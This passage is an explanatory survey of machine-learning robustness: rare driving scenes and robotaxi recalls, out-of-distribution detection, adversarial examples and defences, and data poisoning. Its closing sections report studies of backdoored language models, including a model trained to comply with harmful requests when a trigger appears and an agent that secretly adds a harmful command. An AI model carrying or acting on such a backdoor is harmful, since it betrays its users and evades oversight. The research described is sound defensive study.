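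The overlap shrank quickly in later models. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets built without such a filter, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but it shrank slowly in later models. The best model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A. A much smaller model in the same comparison, also trained on captioned web images, was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet (76.2%) but scored 45.1% on ImageNet-A. Training on web images may have made these models more robust, or it may only have led them to make different mistakes. Their training data may also have included some of the test photographs.

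Filtering can distort comparisons in language tasks too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 language models and found that filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same model as the filter. Rankings changed with the choice of filter, and people often disagreed about the labels of the examples that remained.

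### Rare scenes in driving

Robotaxis drive so many miles that they regularly meet scenes that are very rare in traffic. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated how rare these scenes are from the logs of Waymo, the American robotaxi company where they work. They used automatic rules and a multimodal language model to search 6,391,012 miles of driving for categories such as construction zones, special vehicles and animals or furniture on the road. The search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the miles searched. This figure leaves out scenes that no rule matched, and it depends on the definition of a rare scene. *nuReasoning* (2026), another driving dataset, counts a rare object only if it changes how the car has to drive.

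*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tested models that predict where road users will go next after leaving extreme cases out of their training. In one test, the researchers held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, then removed the irrelevant road users from those scenes, which ideally should not affect the predictions. Four measures of error rose by 20% to 26% on average, compared with about 1% or less for a random split. Some of the increase may be because the held-out scenes are harder for any model, not just unfamiliar. The rate of predicted collisions fell, possibly because fewer road users were left to collide with.

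Recalls in 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to confirm that a rare failure is gone. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars had improperly passed stopped school buses. Waymo, which knew of 12 citations and no collisions, rolled out a software fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that violations in Austin continued in January and reached a total of 24, although Waymo had tested its software on the school district's buses in December. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix.

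Other rare scenes have also led to recalls. In July, Zoox, another robotaxi company, issued a software recall because smoke could confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had already issued a recall over freeway construction zones.

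These reports do not give the number of school buses or closed lanes that the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. They also do not establish that a lack of training examples caused the errors. But the errors are consistent with the arithmetic above. Even 299 staged encounters with a school bus, all handled correctly, would only rule out failure rates of 1% or more, and a large fleet may meet far more than 299 buses.

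### Collecting, simulating and abstaining

The most direct remedy is to collect rare examples deliberately. If rare driving makes up 0.03% of miles, reviewers sampling at random would have to check more than six million miles to find 2,000 miles of it. With an automatic search, Waymo's reviewers had to check only 6,888. But a search finds only what its designers know to look for, and examples of one rare kind may not help with another. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. Collecting many examples of a rare class also makes the class look more common than it is, which causes false alarms unless engineers correct the predicted odds.

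Synthetic examples can cover events that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as a child running into a motorway, but they can be unrealistic. Navarro and colleagues warn that when a model does badly on simulated aggressive drivers, the cause may be implausible simulated movement rather than a weakness in the model. A model trained on unrealistic examples may also learn features that exist only in the simulator. Simple alterations of existing photographs help little with the hardest cases. The best of the augmentation methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 7.3%.

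A system can also decline to answer. It computes a score *S(x)* for how familiar an input seems, such as the model's highest class probability, and accepts the prediction only if

$$S(x) \ge \lambda$$

Engineers often set the threshold λ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If the detector then catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs, and one X-ray in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a hospital with 100,000 X-rays would refer 60 unfamiliar and 4,995 familiar ones to a radiologist. The detector would miss the other 40 unfamiliar X-rays.

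Spurious correlations make out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds and showed them landscapes without the birds. With no correlation between bird and background in training, the detector wrongly accepted 60% of the landscapes as in-distribution. When 90% of the birds were on their usual background, it accepted 74%. For pictures of house numbers, which share neither birds nor backgrounds with the training data, the figure rose from 15% to 44%. Results varied widely between runs. At a correlation of 70%, a detector that measured distance in the network's internal features accepted under 1% of unrelated images but 69% of the landscapes.

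Detectors are also unlikely to catch inputs from hidden subgroups. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain looks much like any other X-ray, so the model may classify it as healthy with high confidence. When a detector does flag an edge case, the system makes no prediction on an input it was meant to handle. If the flagged inputs come mostly from one small group of patients, those patients lose most of the benefit of the model.

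Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A hospital can pass an X-ray to a radiologist, but a car at motorway speed can't simply stop in its lane. The operator can instead keep the car out of places where it is unreliable. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide, leaving its cars mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

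## Deliberate attacks on inputs

Noise and blur degrade an image in ways that don't depend on the model, so most such changes do little harm. An attacker, however, can search all the available changes for the most harmful one. If the model gets the altered input wrong, that input is an adversarial example.

Write *S* for the set of changes the attacker can make. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss:

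$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

and submits *x* + *δ*\*. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest change that alters the prediction.

This search needs a smooth loss, because a count of errors does not show which small changes bring the model closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the model gives the correct label, but maximising it can favour the wrong change. Suppose one change leaves the correct label with 40% and two wrong labels with 30% each, for a loss of 0.92. Another leaves the correct label with 45% and a wrong one with 50%, for a loss of 0.80. Maximising the loss selects the first change, although only the second causes an error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites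 a proof by Robey and colleagues that maximising cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example that exists.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The fraudster in the X-ray example wants the classifier to label a healthy chest "pneumonia", while a less demanding attacker would accept any wrong label. In a white-box attack, the fraudster knows the classifier's parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't, and must either submit images and observe the outputs or develop the attack on a similar network. The fraudster might be allowed to change each pixel's brightness by up to eight steps on a 255-step scale.

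Researchers usually limit the norm of the change *δ*. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a small ten-class benchmark, has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by up to 8/255. Under an ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit of 0.5, the attacker can change every value by 2.3/255 or change a few pixels by more.

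The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 8/255 and measured its accuracy against several attackers:

| Where the attacker computed the changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On a copy trained in the ordinary way | 86.0% |
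| On a separately trained copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| On the network itself, in 7 steps | 50.0% |
| On the network itself, in 20 steps | 45.8% |

The threat model therefore serves as the domain in the general definition of robustness, and accuracy under attack is meaningless without a specified threat model.

### Why tiny changes can be enough

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 10,000 features, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.02 lowers the score by subtracting 0.02 where the weight is positive and adding 0.02 where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2.0. An input that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the model no longer predicts "positive".

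If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller. Random changes would need to be about 75 times their typical size to flip the same prediction.

Whether 2.0 is a large shift depends on how much scores normally vary. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The attack therefore moves the score by two standard deviations while moving each feature by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

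*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a general rule for the largest possible shift in a model's score. With *n* features, an average weight size of *m* and a limit of *ε* on the change to each feature, that shift is *εmn*, so it grows with the number of features even if the limit stays the same. The growth is proportional to *n* only if the average weight size stays fixed. If the weights shrink as features are added, so that the spread of scores stays the same, the largest shift still grows, but only in proportion to √*n*.

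### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but designers build it largely from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Over a short distance, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input then plays the role of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this for their fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

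One network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each by up to 0.25, which left the digits readable to people. On a photograph, changing pixel values by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

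Training on random noise of the same size still left the digit network with an error of 86% to 90% under attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary, which is far from a typical input in most random directions but very close in a few directions.

The arithmetic is only approximate for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The robustly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Deep networks do have an advantage over linear models, whose scores change at the same rate everywhere. A deep network's output can in principle stay nearly constant around each training example while the network still separates the classes.

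### Adversarial training

Since ordinary training asks only for a low loss on unaltered inputs, Mądry and colleagues change the objective to the loss after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training procedure first works on the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, by running projected gradient descent against the current network. It starts from a random point in *S*, then repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and moves the image back inside *S* if it has left. The procedure then works on the engineer's problem, the outer minimum, by adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images.

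For a linear score, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attack lowers the margin (the score in favour of the correct label) by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2.0 in the example with 10,000 features. Training therefore keeps only the weights that add more to the margin than the attack removes through them.

For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues had to show that the search finds nearly the worst change. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search can only underestimate the worst loss, so adversarial training gives no guarantee.

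The success of adversarial training also depends on the attacks used and the size of the network. Networks trained on single-step attacks that were allowed to make large changes to the input became resistant to those attacks but not to attacks with many steps. Small networks trained on strong attacks predicted the same class for every image. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

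Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, which fell from 95.2% to 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 network. An example adapted from work by Tsipras and colleagues shows how such a loss can be unavoidable. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Another 10,000 features each have a mean shifted towards the label by only 0.03, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has the same shift but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 away from the label reverses that shift, and the average then matches only 0.1% of the time. The sign of the single feature still matches 90% of the time, because a change of 0.06 is too small to flip it. A model that has to withstand this attacker must therefore give up almost ten points of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

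### Why many defences failed

Researchers have proposed hundreds of other defences, such as cleaning the input, adding randomness or detecting suspicious images. According to Brau and colleagues, a defence often works against known attacks until someone tries a stronger or merely better-tuned one.

Many of these defences hid the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose an engineer protects the linear model above by rounding every feature to the nearest tenth. After a tiny change, 0.34 still rounds to 0.3, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The model now looks robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when choosing the direction, and adds or subtracts 0.02 as before. If the values are evenly spread, about a fifth of the features, or 2,000, cross a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The total shift is 2,000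 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 2.0, the same as without the defence.

An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws if the defence uses randomness, or searches for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector if the defence is a detector. Even combining models gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks, and its error was 87.9% when they designed the attack against one member and 91.1% when they designed it against all twelve.

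*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined. Many of the original evaluations had included attacks meant to be adaptive, but the designers had an incentive to stop once their attacks failed, whereas a real attacker would keep trying.

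RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, AutoAttack, on every model to prevent inflated results. It accepts only certain kinds of model, because a fixed set of attacks can't suit every defence, and it invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

### Certified guarantees

A failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. A certificate provides a lower limit, because it proves that no change below a stated size can alter a particular prediction. Exact proofs become impractical as ordinary networks grow, so most methods change the classifier to make the proof easier.

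Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and returns the most common prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. If the winning label would get a share *p* of all possible votes, with *p* above one half, then no change with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm below

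$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who moves the input by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case the winning share falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which is above one half as long as *r* is below *R*. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, *R* is 0.64.

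The votes are only a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all 1,000 votes agree, then *p* is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and *R* can't exceed about 2.5*σ*. With 100,000 votes, that limit rises only to 3.8*σ*. More noise increases the radius for a given share of votes but also makes the copies harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet predictions as correct under any change with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm below 0.5. That limit is small for such large images. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, it allows each value to change by about a third of one brightness step (1/255). The usual ImageNet attack can change each value by up to 4/255, which gives an ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm of up to 6.1.

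Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change. If moving the input by some distance moves the vector of scores by at most *L* times that distance, the network has a Lipschitz constant of *L*. For ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes, the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 × *L* is a certificate. With *L* = 1 and top scores of 1.0 and 0.6, it is 0.28. Computing it takes one run of the network, compared with thousands for smoothing. Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the upper bound found by multiplying their layers' constants is usually too large to be useful. For twenty layers that can each double a change, that bound is about a million. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to keep the scores far apart.

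Making these networks certifiable lowers their accuracy. A 2022 design, AOL, was 71.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and certified as correct on 49.0% of images at an ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters, beat earlier designs on nearly every measure except certified accuracy at that radius. Enlarging it further raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, so its designers added synthetic training images to counter the fall.

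Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. The certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change its pixel values by far more than any of these limits allow.

### Current results for image classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table lists the most robust model for each test and the average drop in accuracy on unaltered inputs across all models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of identical design.

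| Dataset | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ<sub>2</sub>, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

The accuracy losses may be underestimated for the CIFAR tests, because about a quarter of the robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked. The leaderboard may also miss recent progress, since its newest model dates from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports accuracy gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both with and without attacks. It uses the internal features of image generators as an additional guide during training.

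Stronger attacks could lower the leaderboard scores again. Le and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack and other attacks did in most of the settings they tested. Some of those settings limit only the total change across all images, so the attacker can change some images more than others. The leaderboard scores therefore can't be corrected directly from these results.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computation would close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to design a network that reached 73.7% accuracy under attack. The formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that ceiling would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

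Part of that ceiling comes from the test. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. By the researchers' criterion, 727 of these images no longer showed the labelled object clearly. In 39% of the 727, most of the human viewers saw the same wrong object as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy would be 79.5%. The human viewers were few and not independent of the research, but the finding suggests that even a perturbation of 8/255 can change the correct label of an image only 32 pixels wide.

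### Linearity or useful features

The linear explanation accounts for the effect of many small changes and also fits the fact that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. If models trained on similar data learn similar weights, the same change should cause errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing a deep network with a simple linear classifier and with a far less linear model. On attacked images that both models in a comparison got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the less linear model did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

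In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a reason why networks give weight to patterns that people can't see, which linearity doesn't explain. In their view, images contain patterns that predict the label in new photographs as well as in the training set, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Ordinary training uses whatever predicts the label, so it uses these "non-robust features" too. The 10,000 weak features in the example above are of this kind.

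To test the idea, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the small changes must have carried information that a network can use to recognise cats and other classes. In a stricter version, every class got the label of the next class in the list, so that relying on the visible object would always give the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

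The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. Goh found that some ordinary, robust features had leaked into the altered images in the random version and could explain part of the accuracy there, but not in the stricter version. Wallace trained networks on unaltered images that another network had misclassified, using that network's wrong labels, and they too did much better than chance on correctly labelled data. The original result may therefore be one case of a broader effect, in which a network's mistakes contain much of the information it has learned. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that look like plain defects in one model, since they did not transfer between networks and a new network learned nothing useful from them.

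The evidence supports the claim that predictive features cause some adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that they cause all of them. It is also compatible with the linear account. Linearity explains how thousands of weak signals add up, and the feature account explains why training gives those signals weight.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 other robust models, and concludes that robustness does not ensure that a network categorises images as people do. The attacked images that misled people and the network in the same way do suggest, however, that if adversarial training removes the non-robust features, the remaining ones might match those that people use.

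### Physical attacks and realistic attackers

In the experiments so far, the attacker sets each pixel exactly. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to alter the object in front of it, without control over distance, angle or light. A carefully tuned pattern can stop working when any of these changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues solved this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) by maximising the average loss over many simulated views:

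$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

where *t* is a random combination of changes such as rotation and lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle that a standard classifier labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints. Other researchers printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier read it as a speed limit sign in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was one the researchers had trained themselves, and it only labelled signs, so the result does not show that a complete self-driving system would have failed to stop.

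The stickers were plainly visible, but they worked as an attack because passers-by would take them for graffiti. A limit on pixel changes does not capture that condition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) generalised this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a convincing real case in which an attacker must start from a given input and make only imperceptible changes, and found none. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A spammer can write any message that still sells the product, and someone uploading a pirated film can crop or recolour it as long as viewers will still watch. Loan applicants who adapt to a lender's rule are limited by how much the changes cost them, not by how visible the changes are.

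Attackers who can choose freely among ordinary inputs do not need to alter any of them. They can submit one after another until the model errs. Adversarial training can make this easier. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially got 12.7% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 4.8% after ordinary training. An attacker picking images at random would need about eight attempts on average to fool the adversarially trained network and about 21 to fool the ordinary one.

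Small-perturbation limits are still useful because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails under the small limit also fails under the realistic one. But a model can pass under the small limit and still fail under the realistic one, so a good score is weak evidence of security. Mądry and colleagues presented the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit as a starting point and called for better measures of what people perceive as similar. RobustBench mostly justifies the tests by other benefits, such as models whose decisions are easier to interpret.

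The fraudster with the X-ray resembles the assumed attacker more than most attackers do, because the image has to belong to a particular patient and may have to pass a radiologist's inspection. But submitting a sick patient's X-ray under the healthy patient's name would be simpler, and adversarial training would not prevent it.

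## Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data before the model is deployed. The training procedure runs as designed, but the resulting model makes errors on inputs that may be ordinary. A hospital's model could fail this way even if its patients and scanners stayed the same. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) uses a threat model in which the attacker adds training examples but leaves the test data unchanged.

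Write P for the distribution the engineers want to train on and N for whatever the attacker adds. If a share ε of the training examples is poisoned, the training set comes from

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon N$$

The share ε is the contamination fraction. Even if the deployment distribution Q equals P, training has fitted the model to P<sub>ε</sub>.

### What ten bad points can do

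If an attacker adds ten false measurements at 1,000 to a set of 1,000 genuine ones that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the contamination fraction is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The mean moves to 10,000/1,010, or about 9.9, far from every genuine measurement. The median moves up five places in the sorted list, from 0 to about 0.01. If the false measurements are at a million instead, the mean rises to about 9,900 and the median stays at about 0.01.

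The same contrast applies to training, where a model that predicts one number for everybody learns the mean if it minimises squared error and the median if it minimises absolute error. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, studies estimates that a small share of bad data can't move far. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), the median's error on such a bell curve is at most proportional to ε, and no method can do fundamentally better. More data would not help, because two slightly different clean distributions, each with suitable poison added, can produce the same P<sub>ε</sub>.

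Inputs with many features are harder to protect. With 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1, a typical genuine point lies about √10,000, or 100, from the centre. An attacker can place 1% of the points at that distance, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 1. Taking the median of each feature separately does not solve this, since the attacker can shift all 10,000 medians by 0.0125, which adds up to a distance of 1.25. The poisoned points can be detected only as a group, by the variance along their direction, which is about 100 instead of 1. Diakonikolas and Kane survey efficient methods, then only a few years old, whose error does not grow with the number of features.

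### Three aims, and what a test set reveals

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) divides poisoning attacks into three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning causes errors on inputs chosen in advance, such as one patient's X-rays. A backdoor is in effect a planted spurious correlation. It causes errors only when a trigger is present, such as the grey square that the hospital's insider added to X-rays of pneumonia.

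If indiscriminate poisoning lowers the X-ray classifier's accuracy from 92% to 80%, a test on 10,000 clean images will reveal the drop. An error on one chosen X-ray changes the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a backdoor need not change it, because no clean image carries the square. The test is even more misleading if the insider acts before the engineers split the data. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 X-rays carry the square and a false "healthy" label. About 50 of them end up in the test set, where the backdoored classifier's answers are counted as correct because they match the false labels.

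*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a backdoor's effect on accuracy on clean inputs in a simple model with one artificial neuron. The effect is tiny and proportional to the square of the share of training data that is poisoned, so halving that share cuts the effect to a quarter.

### Early demonstrations

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Each classifier learned from 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs shown in the paper, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The researchers started with a mislabelled digit and altered the image step by step to do more harm, and the final image did far more damage than the wrong label alone. The attacker knew the whole training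 set, which was so small that one image made up about 1% of it.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors a prominent concern. It considered customers who pay someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer could return a network that has excellent accuracy on the customer's own training and validation data but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested indiscriminate poisoning on linear models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. With 8% poisoned data, the predicted dose changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients. With 20%, it changed by 139% or more for half of them in one common type of regression. The doses were calculated from existing records and never given to patients. A hospital that compared the predictions with a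 few hundred trustworthy records would easily notice errors this large.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe an attacker's task as controlling some percentage of the training data. With large language models, this was reassuring, because even 0.1% of the training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. With three random seeds per setting, this made 72 models.

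At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The planted behaviour was narrow, since the model only learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

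Only three counts of poisoned documents were tested, so the number needed could have grown with model size from just over 100 to just under 250 without changing the final results. The training curves make a large increase unlikely, since models of different sizes learned the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

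Souly and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to more complex behaviours, and whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a small test, their own pretraining backdoors did not survive that training. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about much larger ones.

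Nobody has fully explained the near-constant count. In the theory of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger of strength *α* succeeds with a poisoned share *π* if

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ (fixed features)} \qquad\qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ (learned features)}$$

If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger has to be 4.5 times as strong for a model with fixed features, but only 2.1 times as strong for one that learns its own. Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the language-model results. Feature learning makes an attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples much easier, but in the theory, a trigger of fixed strength still requires poisoning a fixed share of the data.

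### Tests of other behaviours in 2026

Follow-up work in 2026 mostly tested different backdoor behaviours instead of repeating the pretraining experiment at a larger scale. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent that runs commands for its user. The backdoor made the agent add a hidden harmful action when a certain condition was met. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been nearly half of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

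The proportion of clean data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2% limit.

Other fine-tuning experiments needed far fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than a model with 1.5 billion. Therefore, 250 is not a general threshold, and the number needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the training method.

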